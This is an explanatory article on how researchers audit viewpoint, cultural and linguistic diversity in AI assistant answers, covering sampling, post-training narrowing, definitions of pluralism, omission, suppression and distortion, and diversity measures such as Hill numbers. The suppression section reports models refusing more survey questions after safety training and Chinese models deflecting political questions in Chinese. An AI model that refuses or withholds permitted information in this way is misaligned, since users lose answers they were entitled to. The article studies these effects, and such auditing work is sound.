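# Measuring viewpoint, cultural and linguistic diversity in AI assistant outputs

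## How assistants produce answers, and what an audit of their diversity consists of

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot that a company builds by adding its own instructions, filters and often web search to a large language model. People ask assistants about elections, illnesses, history, recipes and religious duties. Researchers and regulators run audits to find out whether minority views, cultures and languages appear in the answers, and in what form. An auditor puts a set of questions to one or more assistants, sorts the answers, and compares them with a baseline, which is a distribution or list of views, claims, cultures or language forms from another source, such as an opinion survey or search engine results.

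### Sampling

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random choice is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two possible tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, these stay the same at T = 1, become about 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5, and become about 0.60 and 0.40 at T = 2. At T = 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

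The same question can therefore get different answers, since an early token affects every token after it. Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. A view missing from one answer may appear in the next, so an auditor who wants to know what a system tends to produce has to ask the same question many times.

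Asking a model the same question many times may still produce little variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time. Yet it described the 70/30 split correctly when they asked for the whole distribution. So how often a view appears across repeated answers is a poor guide to what the model has learned about how common that view is.

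### Training, retrieval and filters

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text. The resulting base model reflects the proportions of that text. Peterson (2024) notes in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that language models recall facts that occur often in the training data better than rare ones. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on example requests with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a program's check.

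Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked diversity through these stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meaning. They measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings. In the version that answers directly, instruction tuning removed 38% of the base model's diversity, preference training removed another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%, leaving 34%. In the version that reasons at length first, instruction tuning alone removed 62%. The example responses used to tune that version came from only two other models, and the choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as the training method. Variety of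 wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell, so an auditor who counted distinct words would have missed the loss.

Some of that loss is welcome, because training also removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers only, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on an instruction-following test. This comparison requires an answer key, which contested questions don't have. On PRISM, a set of conversations about value-laden subjects, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

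Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the narrowing effect of preference training to raters' taste for typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns higher probability. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. Among equally good answers, this taste makes the trained model's probabilities proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to a power γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the taste and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With γ = 3, a 70/30 split becomes roughly 93/7. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) contains a related proof that, when two groups' preferences conflict, preference training can give the majority's answer a probability far above the majority's share of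 the population.

Narrowing is common but not universal. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the chance that two model answers match with the chance that two human answers do. On survey questions, three of four small models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people. On programming problems, where the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact repetition, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Whether a model is too narrow depends on which population it is compared with.

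Three further parts of the product act after training:

- The chat template is the set of hidden markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that these markers by themselves make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperature.
- Web retrieval fetches pages and places passages from them in the model's input. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that it tends to widen the range of claims, though more for topics about the United States than for countries with fewer sources to fetch. It can also work the other way. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which the fetched pages contain the model's own earlier answers and the responses close in on themselves. A human writer who takes a list of films from ChatGPT could feed the same loop, and no detector of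 AI text would notice.
- Content filters and the company's standing instructions can block an answer, replace it with a refusal or forbid the model to take sides. An outside auditor sees only the result, and a view that a filter removed looks the same as one that the model never learned.

### Assistants compared with recommender systems

Many ideas for measuring diversity come from work on recommender systems, which select and rank existing items (videos, news articles, products) for each user, usually based on past behaviour. A well-known fault of these systems is popularity bias, in which a small set of items gets most of the exposure. Peterson notes that users with rare tastes may receive few or no recommendations for the less popular items they want.

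A recommender selects from a catalogue in which each item has an author and a source, so an auditor can compare what users saw with what was available. An assistant composes one new text instead of offering the user a list to choose from, and there is no list of the other texts it might have composed. One sentence may blend two positions, or mention a position only to dismiss it. The auditor of an assistant therefore has to decide what counts as an item before counting anything. Assistants with web retrieval are a mixed case because their search step ranks existing pages.

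### Which minority, and at what level

The word "minority" covers people who hold an uncommon view, members of a culture, and speakers of a language or dialect. These groups only partly overlap. An English answer may explain a Māori understanding of land in terms that Māori readers accept, and a fluent answer in Welsh may contain only opinions from London newspapers. Wright and colleagues found that, on topics tied to a particular country, what models produced without retrieval matched English Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language. Members of any culture also disagree among themselves, so an answer that presents "the" view of a people can leave out a minority within that culture.

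Auditors can look at one answer, at many answers from one system, or at many systems together, and the results can differ. Suppose a question has four serious positions. A system that lists all four every time is broad in each answer but doesn't vary between answers. A system that argues for one position, picked at random each time, is narrow in each answer but broad over a hundred. If four systems each always defend a different position, each system is narrow, but together they cover all four. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that one model's answers to the same open-ended request were very alike, and that different companies' models also gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

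### Why narrowness may matter, and when it does not

Peterson calls the long-run danger knowledge collapse, in which the set of information available to people shrinks over time, along with their sense that anything outside it is worth looking for. Peterson simulated 25 learners who could buy either a sample from the full range of knowledge or a cheaper AI sample that left out everything far from the middle. With no discount on the AI sample, public knowledge ended at a distance of 0.09 from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 20% discount raised the distance to 0.22, and a 50% discount raised it to 0.40. The damage grew over time only if each new generation assumed that its predecessors' picture covered everything there was to know. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, especially that AI cuts off rare material, and don't measure any real society. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge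 Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a different route, in which people who work something out for themselves also add to shared knowledge, but ready-made AI recommendations give them less reason to make the effort.

A related idea, algorithmic monoculture, refers to dependence on a few similar models, so that everyone shares one model's gaps. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models and retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but four models did best over all ten. The models were tiny by present standards, and the experiment measured how well they predicted text, without involving human readers.

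Evidence from actual use is limited and mixed. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of GPT usage data showed sudden, lasting drops after new versions came out, but also rose during some periods.

Users often need one standard answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by what variation would be useful. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" calls for no variation, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. A mathematics problem allows different methods but a single result, a question about why Newton is famous allows different factual perspectives, and a request for advice allows different views. Most of the dispute about minority views concerns the last two kinds, and an auditor who includes the others will count correct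 agreement as a fault.

### The five choices in an audit

An auditor has to choose the questions, how to word them, how to code the answers (turn free text into something countable), the measure and the baseline. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) examines which topics disappear as models narrow. The table compares its choices with those of Wright and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues.

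| Choice | Wright and colleagues | Peter and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 155 topics, most of them tied to one of 12 countries | Solutions to climate change | 100 open-ended requests from real chats |
| How put | 200 templates, such as a request for an essay | 64 paraphrases, 50 answers to each | 50 answers to each request |
| Coding | A language model splits answers into claims; software groups claims with the same meaning | A language model extracts key terms; people and software sort them into 48 topics | Embeddings |
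| Measure | Hill-Shannon diversity, an effective number of distinct claims | Change in how often each topic appears | Average similarity between answers |
| Baseline | Top 40 Google results | The same models before instruction and preference training | Answers to unrelated requests |

Each of these choices can change the result. Jiang and colleagues illustrated their finding with metaphors about time, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve subjects and found that time was among the least varied. The phrasing of the prompt also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a list of states with probabilities, the models gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large body of pre-training text.

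Auditors increasingly code answers with an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's answers. In a small study by Jain and colleagues, with 22 people and 105 pairs of answers, judges given instructions for each type of task correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority human verdict on whether two answers differed meaningfully. Embeddings reached 0.78 and a comparison of vocabulary 0.63. But Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human ratings per item, found that judges tracked human ratings less well where raters disagreed, which is where minority views are likely to matter most.

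A coding rule can change the result even when the measure stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 metaphors for time by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. When answers that offered several metaphors were excluded, the effective number fell to 1.86.

The choice of baseline probably affects an audit's conclusion the most. In 79% of cases, Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity above 0.8 among one model's answers to the same request, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore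 comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody yet knows how similar people's answers would have been.

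## What it means to surface, omit, suppress or distort a minority view

An assistant surfaces a view when it presents that view to a user who has not asked for it by name. Auditors can disagree about whether a reply does this. For example, a user might ask whether 16-year-olds should have the vote, and the assistant might reply that some people favour the change but are mistaken. An auditor who counts mentions will record the view as present, while one who looks for its supporters' reasons will record it as absent.

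### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give three definitions of a pluralistic system:

- Overton pluralism means that the answer sets out every reasonable view on the question. Political scientists call the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time the Overton window. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it.
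- Distributional pluralism means that the system is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.
- Steerable pluralism means that, when a user specifies a perspective, the system gives an answer that is consistent with it.

An assistant can satisfy any one of these and fail the other two. Suppose 60% of a population opposes letting 16-year-olds vote, 30% supports it, and 10% would allow it only in local elections.

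| What the assistant does | Overton | Distributional | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out all three positions every time, even when the user asks for a supporter's case | Yes | No | No |
| Gives one position at random in the proportions 60/30/10, whatever perspective the user asks for | No | Yes | No |
| Opposes votes at 16 by default, but argues any of the positions faithfully on request | No | No | Yes |

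An assistant that always sets out all three positions fails the distributional test because each position appears in every answer. If an assistant picks positions in the population's proportions, a user who asks it ten times still has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power 10) of never seeing the local-elections view. An assistant that argues any position on request is useful only to people who already know the position exists. It may serve members of a minority well while everyone else remains unaware of their view.

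Sorensen and colleagues note that one model may be unable to meet all three definitions, because Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. They conflict when both apply to the same request, so an assistant could still set out all the views by default and imitate a population when a researcher asks it to simulate a poll.

Each definition also handles some cases badly. Overton pluralism can create a false balance by listing a view with little support beside one that most people hold. To address this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Distributional pluralism reproduces common opinions even when they are harmful. It also needs a target population, and a product with users worldwide has no obvious one. Steerable pluralism becomes unclear when members of the group disagree. Catholics disagree about contraception, for example, so a request to answer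 "as a Catholic would" has no single faithful answer on that topic.

Training appears to work against distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of several older models with survey answers from different countries. Tuning Gemma 7B raised the distance between its answers and Americans' from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. Training may do less harm to Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the suggestion that the two are compatible, because long conversational answers typically include a few perspectives, but those few can still leave out the minority's. The same review counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, although an assistant that adapts to each user's values may well show that user fewer views.

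### Groups and knowledge

These definitions mostly concern people's views. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) argues that a system can represent every group and still give a narrow picture of what is known. It defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a system can give.

For a given question, let A be the set of all valid answers and A′ the set of answers the system gives. Coverage is the portion of A that appears in A′. It is narrow when the number of valid answers given, |A ∩ A′|, falls below a threshold τ. Kirsten and colleagues leave τ open because a sensible value depends on the question, the number of valid answers and the user's purpose. Coverage also depends on which answers are included in A. Wikipedia lists 12 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and the mathematical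 literature contains at least 200. An assistant that always gives the same proof covers 8% of Wikipedia's list and at most 0.5% of the literature.

Group diversity concerns who is represented. To adapt an example from Kirsten and colleagues, suppose three communities each know three remedies for a crop disease, and all nine are different. An assistant that mentions one remedy from each community treats the communities equally but covers only three of the nine remedies. An assistant that gives all 12 proofs about primes is epistemically diverse, though no community has a stake in any of them. Group and epistemic diversity overlap where people's position in society gives them knowledge that others lack.

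The definition is harder to apply to contested questions because somebody has to decide which answers are valid. Kirsten and colleagues assume an outside judge of validity and test only uncontested subjects. They tested ten models, from small open ones such as Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by newer releases.

In the first experiment, each model gave ten proofs for each of nine mathematical problems, and GPT-5 sorted the proofs by strategy. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave only Euclid's proof. For Fermat's little theorem, GPT models preferred proofs using Euler's theorem, while Gemini models used induction. The researchers told GPT-5 to ignore whether a proof was correct, so the experiment measured the variety of strategies attempted, which may exceed the variety of valid proofs.

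The other experiment covered six professions, with six prompts for each, such as "Name a well-known physicist" or a request for a poem about one. Ten models answered each prompt 100 times. In their 6,000 answers about physicists, the models named 70 of the 1,077 people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, or about 6%. Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking for all 100 of its short articles.

The percentages depend heavily on the length of the list. The models named 24% of the 316 women philosophers listed on Wikipedia and 2% of the 4,983 composers, even though they named more composers (121) than women philosophers (77). Kirsten and colleagues also had no human comparison group. Most people would probably think of Einstein too, so the experiment doesn't show that assistants are narrower than their users.

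### What appears by default and what a user can recover

A model may still produce a name that never appears in its ordinary answers if it is probed more strongly. Kirsten and colleagues call the range of answers that ordinary prompting produces accessible diversity, and the range that stronger probing can recover latent diversity. To measure latent diversity, they opened a new conversation for each answer, listed everyone the model had already named, and told it to choose somebody else. Gemini 3 Flash gave only one name across 100 ordinary answers to "Name a well-known physicist", but 97 different names with the growing list of exclusions.

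Few users would go to such trouble, so the researchers also tried a conversation in which the user keeps asking for a different person, and a single request for ten answers. On average, ten ordinary answers contained 2.9 different valid names, ten answers with exclusions contained 7.8, and ten turns of conversation contained 8.2. The single request for ten answers also produced more different valid names than ordinary prompting for every model. A name that appears after "Can you suggest a different person?" still counts as surfaced, because the user named nobody. An audit's result therefore depends on how many of these follow-up requests the auditor allows.

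Probing with exclusions was meant to approximate an upper limit, but it sometimes recovered less than ordinary prompting. Asked for a short biography of a chemist, Qwen 2.5 produced 23 valid names in 100 ordinary answers and only 3 with exclusions. A probe may therefore fail to recover an item because the model lacks it or because the probe itself disrupted its answers.

### Omission

An omission is the absence of an item that the baseline contains, whatever the cause. An auditor can establish one without knowing how the model works, but must justify the baseline.

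In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) analyse erasure, a stronger charge that includes a moral judgement. By their definition, a system erases something when its output gives that thing less emphasis than a better alternative would, meaning one that does less to reproduce an undesirable social pattern. Both versions must reflect the same base knowledge, which is the information readers expect the output to draw on. A summary therefore doesn't erase people's nationalities if the original article never mentioned them. A general-purpose assistant trained only on English text is harder to excuse for answering badly about non-Western traditions, because users may reasonably expect it to draw on knowledge written in other languages. The system need not be able to produce the better alternative. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure and found that researchers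 rarely specified this alternative.

In the main example, a news summary reports that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" instead of reporting that police officers shot and killed him. The summary mentions the death, the shooting and the police, but it doesn't tell the reader who fired. An auditor using a checklist of topics would miss this omission, and would need a checklist of claims to see that the most important one is missing.

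Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used agreement among models as the baseline for identifying omissions. They analysed descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models in the six official languages of the United Nations. They called an outright refusal hard censorship. They counted it as soft censorship when a model failed to mention something, such as a crime or a contribution to human rights, that at least 80% of the models giving a valid description attributed to the person. They acknowledge that this baseline may inflate the omission rates of non-Western models, because most of the models are Western, and that some models with high rates, including Claude, also wrote shorter answers. They use "censorship" loosely, because an outsider usually can't establish intent. Their soft censorship is a measure of omission, and calling it suppression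 would take more evidence.

### Suppression

A minority view is suppressed when the system can produce it but training, filtering or product design keeps it out of ordinary answers. An omission counts as suppression only if the view would have appeared without that interference. An auditor can look for the view in answers to direct requests, in the model's output before tuning, or in answers in another language.

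A direct request is the easiest test to run, but finding the item this way is weak evidence of suppression on its own. Gemini 3 Flash could name 97 physicists, but leaving 96 of them out of an answer wouldn't mean that Google had suppressed them. Some items don't appear simply because they are rare. The auditor needs to show that something made the item rarer, and needs enough answers to rule out chance. If a view appears in 10% of an untuned model's answers and tuning doesn't change that rate, the probability that the view is missing from 100 of the tuned model's answers is about 0.00003. If the untuned rate is only 1%, that probability is 37%.

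A failed request doesn't rule out suppression either. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side soon dominated the models' default answers. With further training, the models also became worse at taking the opposing side when told to. In most of these failures, the model seemed no longer to recognise which answer expressed the opposing view (a "can't" failure). Less often, it recognised the answer but didn't give it (a "won't" failure).

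After a little extra training on recognising both sides, however, Llama 3.1 went from near zero to over 90% on both recognition and steering, though it still largely defaulted to one side. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, which may explain part of the recovery. An auditor who had only the finished model would still have wrongly concluded that the opposing view was never there. Commercial training mixes many goals, so its effect is probably less extreme.

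The base model is therefore the most informative comparison, where the developer publishes it. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) describes a useful design with three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. Running the tuned model both ways separates the effect of training from that of the template. The design can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, because the public tuned model has had both.

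When developers publish a model's intermediate versions, auditors can measure how its refusal rate changes between training stages. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They looked most closely at 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. The largest Olmo 3 model refused these questions 9% of the time after instruction tuning, 19% after preference training and 36% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate.

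Zahraei and colleagues also examined the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options when they refused to answer. These probabilities matched national survey averages slightly better than the models' freely given answers did (0.718 versus 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppression failures and another 9 as representational bias, where models answered readily but misrepresented the population's views. Because the difference in accuracy is small and the method is too unstable to support a conclusion about any single question, the steady rise in refusals during training is better evidence of suppression.

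Comparing answers across languages can reveal suppression even when the company publishes nothing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested Chinese models and found that they deflected or gave only qualified help in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A count of outright refusals would have missed this difference. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which even Western models avoided subjects banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, but not in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because censors had already shaped the Simplified Chinese text the models learned from. It fits the definition of suppression even if no AI developer intended it.

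The language test can also mislead. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that DeepSeek's R1 model shows censorship-like behaviour in several languages and that models trained from it inherit this behaviour, so omitting an item in every language doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. A gap between languages can also have causes other than suppression. Zahraei and colleagues found that models matched the surveys less well in Arabic, Persian and Turkish than in English, but could not tell whether the cause was weaker cultural understanding or weaker command of the language.

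Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also look there for information missing from the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found that the reasoning could help recover such information. This is good evidence that the model could produce the information, but weaker evidence of suppression, since a model may also drop a point because it is doubtful or irrelevant.

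### Distortion

A group can appear in an answer and still be badly served. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri et al., 2025) treats both omission and simplification as forms of erasure. Distortion, the wider term, means presenting a group or view in a form that its members or holders would not recognise as theirs.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examined how a model can misrepresent a group when told to speak as one of its members. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, and a document that mentions "a blind person" is often by someone who isn't blind. A model trained on such text and told to speak as a blind person may reproduce what outsiders imagine. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and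 others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then checked which set of answers four models resembled more when told to take on the same identity.

Researchers asked four models to answer as a member of a particular group and describe what life in America is like for someone in that group. Across six measures of similarity, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people, so distortion doesn't affect minorities alone. On political questions, the pattern held for people with impaired vision and non-binary people but not for White people. In an answer about immigration, for example, one model playing a person with impaired vision wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican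 border". The researchers found no such effect on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The models date from 2023, so the rates may no longer hold. The test of distortion is also indirect, because the researchers measured resemblance to outsiders and didn't ask members of each group whether they recognised themselves.

Wang and colleagues found a second fault, which they call flattening. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. When answering as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. Many non-binary people might recognise that experience, and each answer could be accurate on its own. But human participants also described disputes over who counts as non-binary and the use of several sets of pronouns. A reader can detect this kind of distortion only by looking at many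 answers together.

### Variation that does not count as diversity

In two studies, raising the temperature did not fix flat answers. Wang and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers contained as many unusual words and word pairs as human answers, but only because the text had become incoherent. Measures based on meaning still showed less variety than in human answers. Kirsten and colleagues found that a higher temperature changed Gemini 3 Flash's prose but not its subject. Its story about a well-known chemist was about Antoine Lavoisier at both 1.0 and 1.5.

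Errors can also be mistaken for diversity. Under repeated probing, 71% of the names Qwen 2.5 produced were invalid for the profession, and the model named Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. An auditor who counted distinct names without checking them would have rated the model highly.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. In factual tasks, differences between answers point to error or invention. In creative or exploratory tasks, users usually want variety. When the purpose is fair representation, uniform answers erase some groups and stereotype others. When the purpose is safety, uniformity is desirable because an assistant should refuse dangerous requests however people phrase them.

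One request can involve several purposes, as in Dhingra's example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The assistant should be consistent about drug interactions and safe doses, but should offer a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy. An audit that gave the whole answer one diversity score would not separate these two requirements. Dhingra also notes that current models tend to offer variety within one answer at the expense of variety across repeated answers. The framework identifies conflicts between purposes but gives no rule for settling them.

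Dhingra uses "epistemic" for tasks with one correct answer or a small set of them, where variation is mostly a fault, while Kirsten and colleagues use it for the range of valid answers, where variation is often a benefit. They agree that a false answer adds nothing. They differ more on reasoning, where Dhingra stresses the risk that different routes lead to different results, and Kirsten and colleagues stress what a student can learn from a second proof. The broader use, that of Kirsten and colleagues, applies to many ordinary questions. When they had GPT-4o classify 500 short English questions from real chats, it labelled 75% as having more than one valid answer.

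Style is the hardest case. An audit of opinions should count a cheerful and a formal version of the same argument as one view, but for a minority defined by language, the wording itself may be at risk. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 model outputs based on texts in different varieties of English. The models often preserved the meaning, so an audit of claims would have found almost nothing missing, but they removed 10.26% of the cultural markers on average. Politeness conventions, honorifics and other markers of social relationships disappeared 1.9 times as often as distinctive vocabulary.

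## Counting distinct claims, and the comparison with web search

Once an auditor has decided what counts as a separate view or claim, they can list the items in each assistant's answers and count how often each appears. To compare two assistants, the auditor has to turn each list of counts into a single number, and different formulas can rank the assistants differently. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers on language technology that measured diversity. It found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and few authors justified their choice of measure.

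Ecologists had the same problem when comparing wildlife in different places. One complained in 1971 that species diversity had become a "nonconcept". Many have since settled on a family of formulas called the Hill numbers, which some auditors of assistants now use too.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Estève and colleagues build on a framework that Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, published in 2007. It separates three properties of any collection whose items fall into categories:

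- Variety is the number of categories. A wood with 20 species has more variety than a wood with 10.
- Balance is how evenly the items spread across the categories. Three species with 100 animals each are better balanced than three with 150, 100 and 50.
- Disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. Five species of bird and five of insect are more disparate than ten species of insect.

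In an audit, the categories might be views on a policy and the items answers. Variety is the number of views that appear. Balance depends on whether one view dominates, and disparity on whether the views are real alternatives or versions of one position. One of these can rise while another falls. If an assistant used to give one argument for a wealth tax and one against, and now gives six against and none for, variety has gone up and disparity has probably gone down.

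### Two assistants and five views

Suppose an auditor asks two assistants 100 times each whether the voting age should stay at 18, and every answer takes one of five positions.

| View | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it at 18 | 70 | 40 |
| Lower it to 16 for all elections | 20 | 30 |
| Lower it to 16 for local elections only | 8 | 30 |
| Lower it to 16 for people who pay income tax | 2 | 0 |
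| Raise it to 21 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest measure is richness, the number of different views that appear. A scores 4 and B scores 3. The full list has five views, so A's viewpoint coverage is 80% and B's is 60%. But richness counts a view that A expressed twice the same as one it expressed 70 times, even though a user who asks A once has only a 2% chance of seeing the rarer one.

Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of answers that give view i, then

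H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The quantity −ln pᵢ is larger for rarer views, so H is the average surprise at an answer. For A, H is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.08 × 2.53 + 0.02 × 3.91, or about 0.85, and for B it is 1.09. Entropy is hard to interpret because it is a logarithm. An assistant that gives 16 views equally often has an entropy only a third higher than one that gives eight.

Hill-Shannon diversity undoes the logarithm:

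D = exp(H)

The result is the number of equally common views that would produce the same entropy, which is 2.34 for A and 2.97 for B. B therefore scores as 27% more diverse, even though it shows fewer views.

An effective number of this kind often describes what people encounter better than a plain count. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity* (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024) describes two imaginary woods with 20 species of tree each. All the species are equally common in the first wood, while in the second, one species makes up 81% of the trees and the others 1% each. In the illustration, a walker passing 20 trees saw 15 species on one walk and 13 on another in the first wood, but three and four in the second. Richness is 20 for both woods, while Hill-Shannon diversity is 20 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

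Richness and Hill-Shannon diversity both belong to the Hill numbers, which have the general formula

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The auditor chooses the order, q. At q = 0, every view that appears counts equally, and the formula gives richness. As q approaches 1, it gives Hill-Shannon diversity. At q = 2, it gives the inverse Simpson index, 1/Σpᵢ², in which common views dominate. When q is infinite, only the most common view matters.

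| Order | What it gives | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Richness | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | Hill-Shannon diversity | 2.34 | 2.97 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson index | 1.86 | 2.94 |
| Infinite | 1 divided by the largest share | 1.43 | 2.50 |

A leads when q is below about 0.46 and B leads above that. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold advise plotting the result for every value of q so that readers can see where a ranking changes.

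Higher orders suit an auditor who wants to know what a typical user sees after asking once or twice. To check whether a minority view ever appears, richness or viewpoint coverage is more useful, because B has the higher Hill-Shannon diversity of this pair even though it never mentions the taxpayer proposal.

The results of these formulas don't depend on which view has which share. If A had argued 70 times for raising the voting age to 21 and never for keeping it at 18, every figure in the table would be the same. Comparing the shares with those in a population requires a different kind of measure, called divergence.

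### Allowing for similar views

The calculations so far treat all five views as equally different, although two of them differ only in which elections they cover. Leinster and Cobbold add a similarity Zᵢⱼ for each pair of views, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average similarity of two answers picked at random is Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ over all pairs. Rao's quadratic entropy is 1 minus this average, and 1 divided by the average gives an effective number of order 2.

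Suppose lowering the age for everyone in all elections and lowering it for everyone only in local elections have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair of different views has a similarity of 0. B's average similarity rises from 0.34 to 0.484, and its effective number falls from 2.94 to 2.07. A rarely gives the local-elections view, so its effective number falls only from 1.86 to 1.78. B still leads, but much of its advantage came from counting two similar proposals as entirely separate.

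*The Vendi Score* (2022) offers a version that doesn't require sorting the answers first. The auditor makes a table of the similarity between every pair of n answers, divides it by n, and calculates its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to one and show how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). If answers that share a view have similarity 1 and all other pairs 0, the eigenvalues are the shares of the views, and the score equals Hill-Shannon diversity. With the similarity of 0.8 from the example, the score is 2.14 for A and 2.38 for B. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to the other orders.

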